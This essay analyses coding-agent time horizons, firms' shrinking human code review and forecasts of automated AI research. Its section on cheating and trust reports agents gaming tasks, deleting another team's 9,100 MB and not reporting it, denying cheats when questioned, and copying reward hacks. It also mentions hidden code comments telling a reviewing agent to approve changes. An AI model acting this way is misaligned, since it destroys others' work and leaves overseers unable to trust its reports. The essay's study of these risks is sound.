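Ramez Naam used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. Naam derives METR time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and compares them with the horizons inside the two companies. Each horizon is the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

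The gap is larger still against the strongest models of 1 September, which had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's implied internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes.

OpenAI's published success rates give a rough check. Treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints) and draw METR's log-odds line through them:

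| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent rates, but the 80% horizon grew by only 30% in seven months. This fits Naam's claim that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI is growing far more slowly than benchmark extrapolations predict.

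The check is sensitive to small changes in the data, because an 80% success rate is well outside the range observed. If October's figure for the longer tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have doubled to 32 minutes. The horizon's level is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more, and its growth rate by more than that. An error of that size still wouldn't close a 33-fold gap.

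One of the three objections Naam's essay takes up is that ECI may not be the right measure. The conversion adds error, and before November METR considered its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which is well short of 26.7. But 33-fold is five doublings, so the conversion error would have to be enormous to account for all of it.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This is hard to rule out because, as Naam complains, Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. But a lead at Anthropic wouldn't make the benchmark forecasts more accurate for OpenAI and Google, since the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are between each company's work and benchmark results for the same models. A lead of five doublings would also put Anthropic 18 months ahead at METR's fastest recent pace, and its public models aren't close to that far ahead on coding benchmarks.

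The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, as in the earlier time-horizon example, that alone makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter. If 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length. The 50% horizon shrinks much less, which is a good reason to compare horizons at both levels.

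How people estimate task lengths could matter just as much. METR's horizons use newcomers' times, which in its small test were five to 18 times as long as maintainers' times. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, the same work counts as fewer hours in OpenAI's estimates than in METR's, which would explain a large part of the gap. A factor of five from this and another factor of five from impossible tasks would multiply to 25, compared with Naam's ratio of 33. Neither factor is known for OpenAI's tasks, but both are plausible, so Naam's ratio is weak evidence that METR mismeasured what its tasks test.

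The gap matters for a forecast of supervision whatever its cause, because a firm's engineers will keep giving agents impossible requests and unfamiliar code, and somebody has to notice when the result is wrong. To estimate when agents will reach a given 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work, a forecaster should take the date they reach it on the benchmark and add five doublings, which is 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and about 33 months if each takes 6.5. These delays assume that both horizons grow at the same rate. If the 80% horizon at work is growing as slowly as OpenAI's two sets of figures imply, the delay gets longer every month, and the company's own records are a better starting point than the benchmark.

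## Why firms keep human review and when they would drop it

OpenAI and Google build coding agents, and their staff are unusually experienced with them, but most software comes from firms that only buy agents. Those firms, too, care how often an agent finishes a task unaided, but they also care about the cost of having someone review the result and the likely damage if nobody does.

### More code and slower reviews

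The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study in which agents increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software firms shipped. The study used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code submissions, completed work tickets and calendar entries.

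The firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare how each firm changed after adoption with how firms that adopted later or not at all changed over the same months. The comparison is fair only if early adopters would have changed like the others if they hadn't adopted agents. That is plausible because much of the difference in timing comes from how long firms take to complete security checks and legal approval.

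Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Completed tickets rose by a small amount that chance could explain, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The increase in revisions means reviewers were probably not approving everything unread. Some of the revisions may have concerned style, though, and the figures don't separate those from fixes to serious faults.

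Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

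| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI hasn't sped up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and at zero it can't at all. If code (A) and human effort (H) have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means that

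output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code would raise output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

A firm in this position gains little from better agents until it cuts the human work on each change, so it has a strong incentive to cut review. But review is only one of the human steps before a release. Someone also has to decide what to build, and customers have to want it. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps rose, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. Even without review, a 180% increase in commits would probably not produce 180% more useful software.

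### A company that reviewed less

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and AI wrote about 90% of them by the end. Some of that rise would have happened anyway. The paper's main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month.

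The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 68/89), but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

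Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best available evidence that a firm can cut human review sharply without a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that the lost reviews were worthless because, as He and colleagues point out, these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company may also have stopped reviewing its safest changes first.

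Figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers, are less reassuring. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that as Faros' teams went from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and merges with no review at all rose by 31.3%. Faros has a commercial interest in these results because it sells tools to firms worried about such problems, and teams that adopt AI heavily may also be changing in other ways that affect the figures. The results could still be consistent with the earlier finding, because a team can fix an incident without undoing the change that caused it.

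If the whole fall in human review at the company that He and colleagues studied took place in the ten months after the goal was set, the log-odds of a change getting human review fell by 0.13 a month. At that pace, the share of changes getting human review would have fallen below 50% in October 2026 and would reach 10% in February 2028. The company encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so most firms will probably reduce human review more slowly.

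Agents may not have caused the thinner reviews. Awan (2026) compared 669 developers on 103 public projects before and after agents began contributing, with 228 developers on projects without agents as controls. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. The only large change specific to projects with agents was that pull request descriptions grew 76.8% longer. The controls may have been using AI without leaving a trace, so AI could still be part of the cause. But if a wider change in habits is responsible, reviews may keep getting thinner even where agents aren't improving.

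Surveys suggest that most firms haven't gone as far as He and colleagues' company. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports a poll of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the poll. 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, so many firms must be using both. Human review is often shallow, with 58% saying they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% saying they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

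### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a change pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the change contains a serious defect, d is the share of such defects that reviewers catch, L is the loss if one escapes, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents.

Suppose a review costs $50, about half an hour for an engineer who costs the firm $100 an hour, and catches half of all serious defects. Review breaks even when p, the share of changes with a serious defect, equals c/(d × L), which here is $50 divided by half the cost of an escaped defect. That is 2% if an escaped defect costs $5,000 and 0.02% if it costs $500,000. At 0.02%, a firm making 10,000 changes a year would spend $500,000 on reviews and have two serious defects. Reviewers would catch one of them, saving $500,000.

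Now suppose that agents introduce a serious defect in 4% of changes today and that this share halves every six months:

| Loss if a defect escapes | Break-even p | Wait until review stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2% | 6 months |
| $50,000 | 0.2% | 26 months |
| $500,000 | 0.02% | 46 months |

The first and last rows are 40 months apart because a hundredfold fall takes 6.6 halvings. If 60% of a firm's changes belong in the first row, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, the firm would stop reviewing most of its changes in mid-2027 but keep reviewing the last 10% until autumn 2030.

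CodeRabbit already works this way. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. Gill would have an engineer who owns the area review changes to payments, access rights, database structure or shared interfaces. CodeRabbit also tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review loses the exemption until their record improves.

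The rule is sensitive to d, the share of errors that review catches, which varies widely. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1976 IBM report that formal inspections, with trained moderators and checklists, found up to 80% of errors before testing. A hurried approval might catch 10%. Lowering d from 80% to 10% raises the break-even p eightfold, which would end review 18 months sooner. A firm whose reviewers approve code without reading it would be right to drop that kind of review, even if careful review would still be worth the money.

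Delay also adds to the cost of review. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. If delay added $150 to the $50 for reading, the break-even point would quadruple and review would stop being worth its cost a year earlier. A firm may therefore drop review as queues grow, even if its agents haven't improved.

The six-month halving time is an assumption. On the log-odds trend in OpenAI's records, the failure rate halves about every 4.6 months once success rates are close to 100%, which would put the first and last rows 31 months apart. But that trend measures failed tasks, not serious defects in finished changes, and the rarest defects may be the slowest to disappear. If p halved only once a year, the rows would be 80 months apart.

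Few firms have the data to use the formula. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that escape into production, and 24% said theirs track no review metrics. Firms without this data are more likely to decide by habit, by copying others or in reaction to an outage. The formula also relies on averages, which suits a firm that makes thousands of changes. But a start-up that couldn't survive a single $500,000 loss has good reason to keep reviewing past the break-even point.

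### AI reviewers and shared errors

An AI reviewer removes some defects before a person looks. Human review then pays only when

p × m × d × L > c

where m is the share of serious defects that the AI reviewer misses, and d is now the share of those missed defects that a person would catch. If the AI reviewer catches 80%, m is 0.2 and break-even rises fivefold, from 2% to 10% for the $5,000 loss and from 0.02% to 0.1% for the $500,000 one. With p halving every six months, human review stops paying 14 months sooner.

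Anthropic estimated that its reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. A reviewer that caught only that share of serious defects would bring the date forward by three and a half months. Those bugs had already got past other checks, so Anthropic's reviewer would probably do better on ordinary defects. But bugs that cause outages have a large L and matter most to the decision.

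A reviewing model is most likely to miss the errors it shares with the writing model. In the example of the online shop with the wrong delivery times, the model that writes the fix might assume that every customer uses the time zone of their billing address. A second copy of the model, reading the same request, may well assume the same and approve code that sends the wrong time to anyone ordering from abroad. Models from different companies can share errors too, because they learn from much of the same public code.

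Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this. Suppose each of three AI reviewers catches 60% of serious defects. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.4³, or 6.4%. Suppose instead that none of the three can detect a quarter of the defects, and that each catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, so testing one reviewer alone would give the same result. Together, however, they miss 25.6%, four times as many, which would keep human review worthwhile for another year. Adding more such reviewers could not reduce the share below 25%.

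*Agentic Code Review* describes a test in which an engineer ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. The tools seem to miss very different problems. Of the 617 places in the code that received a comment, 93.4% received one from only one tool, and none received comments from all four. This is a good reason to use two different tools instead of one, but it doesn't show that four are enough. If the tools were equally good and found problems at random, so little overlap would mean that each had found only about 4% of the problems. The true share is probably higher, since the tools seem to specialise and some of their comments were presumably wrong. But the test couldn't show what all four had missed, which a firm would need to know before dropping human review.

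Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers with AI help found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. If that is typical, AI review will look productive if measured by the number of comments, but it will do little to reduce m for the defects that cost the most.

### The argument for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) makes the most direct case against human review. It is a position paper with no new experiment, and it proposes that an independent agent should approve routine changes. People would step in when the agent is unsure or when a change is too risky to leave to it.

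Monperrus starts from the purposes of review, which are to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of how its code is changing. Human reviewers are not very good at finding defects. Studies at Microsoft found that they mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep errors in logic. Review also takes up 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all its tests at any hour, fix the problems it finds, and explain the change to the team in writing.

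Monperrus also argues that the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people approve it, can't last. Agent-written code looks right and passes its tests, and checking it thoroughly takes more time than reviewers have. Approval becomes a formality while the review queue keeps growing, so the firm loses both the agents' speed and the protection of review.

The company that He and colleagues studied fits this description well. The typical reviewer there commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after AI arrived, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied fit it less well, because their reviewers asked for more revisions after agents arrived.

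The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that agents are ready. Monperrus relies on SWE-bench, where the best agents passed the tests on more than 70% of problems by late 2025. The maintainer study found merge rates well below such scores, and OpenAI has since abandoned the benchmark. The poor record of human reviewers also doesn't settle whether firms should drop human review. That depends on how many of the defects agents miss would be caught by a person, which the Microsoft studies couldn't measure because they predate agents. If people and agents tend to miss different defects, even a mediocre human reviewer is worth having.

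To address shared errors, Monperrus proposes using several models, requiring them to agree, and training them to say when they don't know. Those measures would help with errors that only one model makes. Monperrus also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in the code, such as a comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the change, and that no complete defence exists. A firm that accepts code from strangers therefore has a reason to keep human review, however well agents program.

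### What people may still be needed for

Defenders of human review mostly accept that nobody can read every line any more. *Agentic Code Review* says this explicitly, and considers near-total AI review defensible for a solo developer with no users. But it objects that a model reviews the code that exists and rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, an agent asked to add a discount code may follow its instructions perfectly but let the code apply to gift cards, because nobody told it that discounts can't. A colleague who remembers last year's complaints would notice the missing rule.

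Monperrus replies that people should settle questions about a system's design before anyone writes code, in design documents and separate architecture reviews. LeadDev's figures give this some support, since only 18% of respondents said their reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. But this works only for questions people think to write down. Monperrus exempts changes that depend on requirements agents haven't seen, though a firm may not know which changes those are until one goes wrong.

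People also learn a codebase by reviewing it. Monperrus thinks agents can explain changes better than a busy colleague would, but admits that teams may lose the informal conversations in which they share knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. A firm that dropped review to save time may not want to spend it on those. The loss would become apparent when something broke. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that, in a survey for the debugging company Undo, the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a product for the problem, but the effect is plausible.

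In the break-even rule, L rises when engineers lose their understanding of the code. If an outage takes twice as long to repair because nobody on the team knows the code, and costs twice as much, the break-even p halves and the end of review is delayed by six months. A firm that set its threshold while its engineers still knew the code would be underestimating L a few years later. Better agents could offset this by doing the repairs themselves, although an agent prone to the original error may not recognise it when making the repair.

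### Liability and regulation

Accountability is the one reason for keeping human review that better agents can't remove. Monperrus accepts that legal and organisational rules assume a named human decision-maker, and would keep human approval for regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability".

The person accountable for the code may not have to be the reviewer. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those who responded, 48% chose the person who requested the change, and only 14% chose the person who approved it. Even in unsupervised development, someone sets the goal and could be held accountable. But that person might not accept the role, since almost half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already feared being held accountable for agents' work.

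Liability delays the end of review by making escaped defects more expensive. If damages and legal fees raise L tenfold, the break-even p falls tenfold, and a p that halves every six months takes another 20 months to reach it. But a firm whose customers bear most of the cost of its mistakes will use a small L and drop review sooner than those customers would want. New liability rules could therefore lead firms that had dropped human review to bring it back.

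Regulation can require human review even when a firm would choose to drop it. If a rule requires a person's approval for 15% of a firm's changes, the share released without human review can't exceed 85%, however reliable the firm's agents become. A regulator that allows lighter oversight may first ask for a record of safe operation, as in Kang's scheme for banks.

Under rules of this kind, firms may keep approving code after they stop reading it. A forecaster should therefore predict separately when firms will stop reading regulated code and when they will stop approving it. The end of reading depends on workload and can come gradually without anyone announcing it, while the end of approval needs a regulator to act.

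### Cheating and trust

So far p has meant the chance of an accidental defect, but agents also cheat. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

The full range of cheating rates is much wider. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A reviewer who read only the code would have seen nothing wrong in one scenario, where an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

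A model's coding skill is a poor guide to how often it cheats. Grok 4.7 scored only seven points below Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 1.1 but cheated about 12 times as often. A firm that compared only their coding scores would miss the difference in cheating, which matters more than the gap in scores when no one reviews the work.

Even a low rate of cheating can keep review worthwhile. Suppose that an agent's accidental defects have fallen to 0.02% of changes, the break-even point for a $500,000 loss, and that one cheat in 20 does serious harm. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs adds 0.04 percentage points, which triples p and delays the end of review by about nine and a half months. If the model cheats in 62.8% of runs, it adds 3.14 points, enough to justify reviewing even the $5,000 changes. Gray Swan chose its scenarios to measure cheating, so rates on everyday work are probably lower.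 But automated tests tend to miss cheating, because it is often a way to pass those tests.

Firms can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model tried to cheat at least some of the time on cybersecurity tasks, and models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheats. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents often copy a cheat they have seen from another agent, even after a reviewer has rejected it. One cheat may therefore lead to many in a team of agents, so firms can't assume that defects in different changes are independent.

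Cheating can fall quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. The confidence interval for the newer model runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the rate could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from about 1.8 to almost 12, before allowing for error in the older figure. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

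A firm that has stopped reviewing one model's code can't assume that it can skip review for the next model, even one from the same company. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and their rates differ almost eightfold. Moving routine work to a cheaper model could immediately raise p, and a careful firm would resume review until it had tested how the new model behaves.

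## Models that date the full automation of coding

Extrapolating a benchmark or a company's records assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace, which may be wrong if coding agents speed up the research that produces better agents. Several published models are designed to account for this feedback. The best known comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

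### What counts as an Automated Coder

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build artificial general intelligence. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point when such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

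The second definition is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software a month without AI, its agents could produce 120 without engineers, and together they produce 2,000. The company would keep the agents if it had to choose, so it meets the definition. But it can keep both, and dismissing the engineers would cut its output by 94%, so it would have every reason to keep people directing and checking the agents.

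### How the AI Futures Model reaches a date

The December 2025 version starts from METR's time-horizon trend. The modellers guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need and extend the trend until it reaches that length, with three adjustments. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI may speed up AI research, which would bring the date forward. And each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the one before. The modellers argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which means an infinite horizon that doubling at a steady rate would never reach.

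The last adjustment matters a great deal. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today and an Automated Coder needs 40,000 hours, about 20 working years. That is ten doublings. The first takes 4.3 months, and the rest follow one of three patterns:

| Each doubling takes | Wait for a 40,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 28 months |
| The same time | 43 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 68 months |

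No existing data can separate these patterns reliably, because they differ by only a few weeks over the first two doublings.

The model measures progress by "effective compute" instead of by months. METR (2025) defines this as the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up computing power to match a newer AI while still using the older algorithms. If that would have taken ten times the computing power, effective compute has risen tenfold, whether the developer bought more chips or found better algorithms. In the model, more effective compute produces better coding agents. These let researchers run experiments sooner and so find better algorithms, which raise effective compute further. A shortage of computing power for experiments limits how fast this loop runs.

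Later stages of the model cover research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. An AI with the taste of the best human researcher is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could automate AI research entirely.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, got a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, then moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Lifland's full forecast gave a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085, so citing the 2032 date alone greatly overstates Lifland's confidence.

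### Extrapolating the speed-up from AI

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project considered its reliance on time horizons a serious weakness, partly because it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. Its preferred replacement is the coding speed-up, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means no benefit, so the method extrapolates the speed-up minus 1:

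months = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1)/(speed-up today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
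|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The date now depends little on the speed-up an Automated Coder would need, which is the hardest number to guess, and much more on the speed-up today, for which estimates differ widely. The estimate of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The estimate of 1.04 is the lower end of the results of a METR study. METR thinks these results are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

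The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 doubled about every two months. But the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose five months as a compromise between a correction of these figures and the views of colleagues who thought growth was slower.

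A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. It gave a date similar to those from the other two, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because they agreed. The agreement seems to justify less confidence than that, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple speed-up model's results before settling on inputs.

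Brendan Halstead handled such doubts in a way worth copying. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. One reason was that agents might become skilled enough before they became trustworthy enough, in which case companies would benefit less from them. That is also the case in which human review would be most likely to continue after agents got better at coding.

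### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters with eight. One motive was that a single parameter, the one that sets whether horizon doublings get easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model uses no time horizons. It consists of two equations:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

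log-odds of f = v × ln(C × S/E)

Here S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f reaches 50%.

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do half, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if AI can do 99%, it gets 100 times as much. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β makes improvements harder to find as software gets better.

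The second equation is a straight line in log-odds, like the one for success rates in OpenAI's records, except that it rises with effective compute. The parameter v sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. METR's model starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. It puts f at between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Starting from the middle of that range and holding growth constant, the wait for 99% depends on v:

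| 1/v | Years from January 2026 to 99% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (fastest in METR's range) | 3.0 | Start of 2029 |
| 2.85 (middle) | 5.7 | Autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 (slowest) | 8.4 | Spring 2034 |

The full model adds feedback from automation, which makes the forecast date earlier, and slower growth in computing power and staff from 2029, which makes it later. METR's note gives the model's median date for 99% automation both as the middle of 2032 and as the second half of that year.

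The model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill or include any effects of AI on the wider economy. It also assumes that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, so it can't date the full automation of anything. Its author spent about 15 hours on it, called the inputs educated guesses, and thought it probably couldn't be tested against earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model appears on METR's *Notes* page, which is for "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation".

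The note argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But the note's model borrows its structure and some of its inputs from earlier ones, including the AI Futures Model, so similar dates from the two are not independent evidence. The model is more useful for showing how much v matters. A forecaster could estimate v by giving older AI models the tasks people now delegate to newer ones and counting how many more the newer ones can do.

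### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved by years in both directions:

| Version | Milestone | Median or main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, a slightly stronger form of Automated Coder | 2027 to 2028 (model) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo); mid-2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
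| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

The dates moved later in December 2025 mainly because the authors changed their model. They had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before it automates all coding, and new evidence had less effect. The November 2026 move came mainly from evidence. It is also larger than the table suggests, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo, the author with the earliest dates, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

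The main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.) They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

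| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of how much work Claude does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

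The earliest date deserves the least weight. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, so the filter discards at least 96% of the simulations and keeps only the most extreme. If the model failed to predict the present, there is little reason to trust its most unusual simulations of the future. The paper describes its search for what went wrong as preliminary.

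A surprise of that size could also mean the measurement is wrong. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with a 1.7-fold speed-up as without one, the odds would rise to 10 to 24, or a 29% chance. For the chance to reach 90%, they would have to be 216 times as likely. A forecaster who had never trusted the August model could start from a higher probability, but would still need to examine METR's findings closely.

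### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

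Some of the acceleration is visible only to people inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only the public models could argue that ability jumped once, with no change in pace before or after. A forecaster should extrapolate a faster pace but not a single jump.

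The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were unsure how to combine them.

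Progress can also speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated compared with a single trend since 2023, and that the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain the change since October 2025, but another new technique could have had a similar effect.

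Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes a different cause. Training compute, which METR ruled out, is separate from the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses an equation in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

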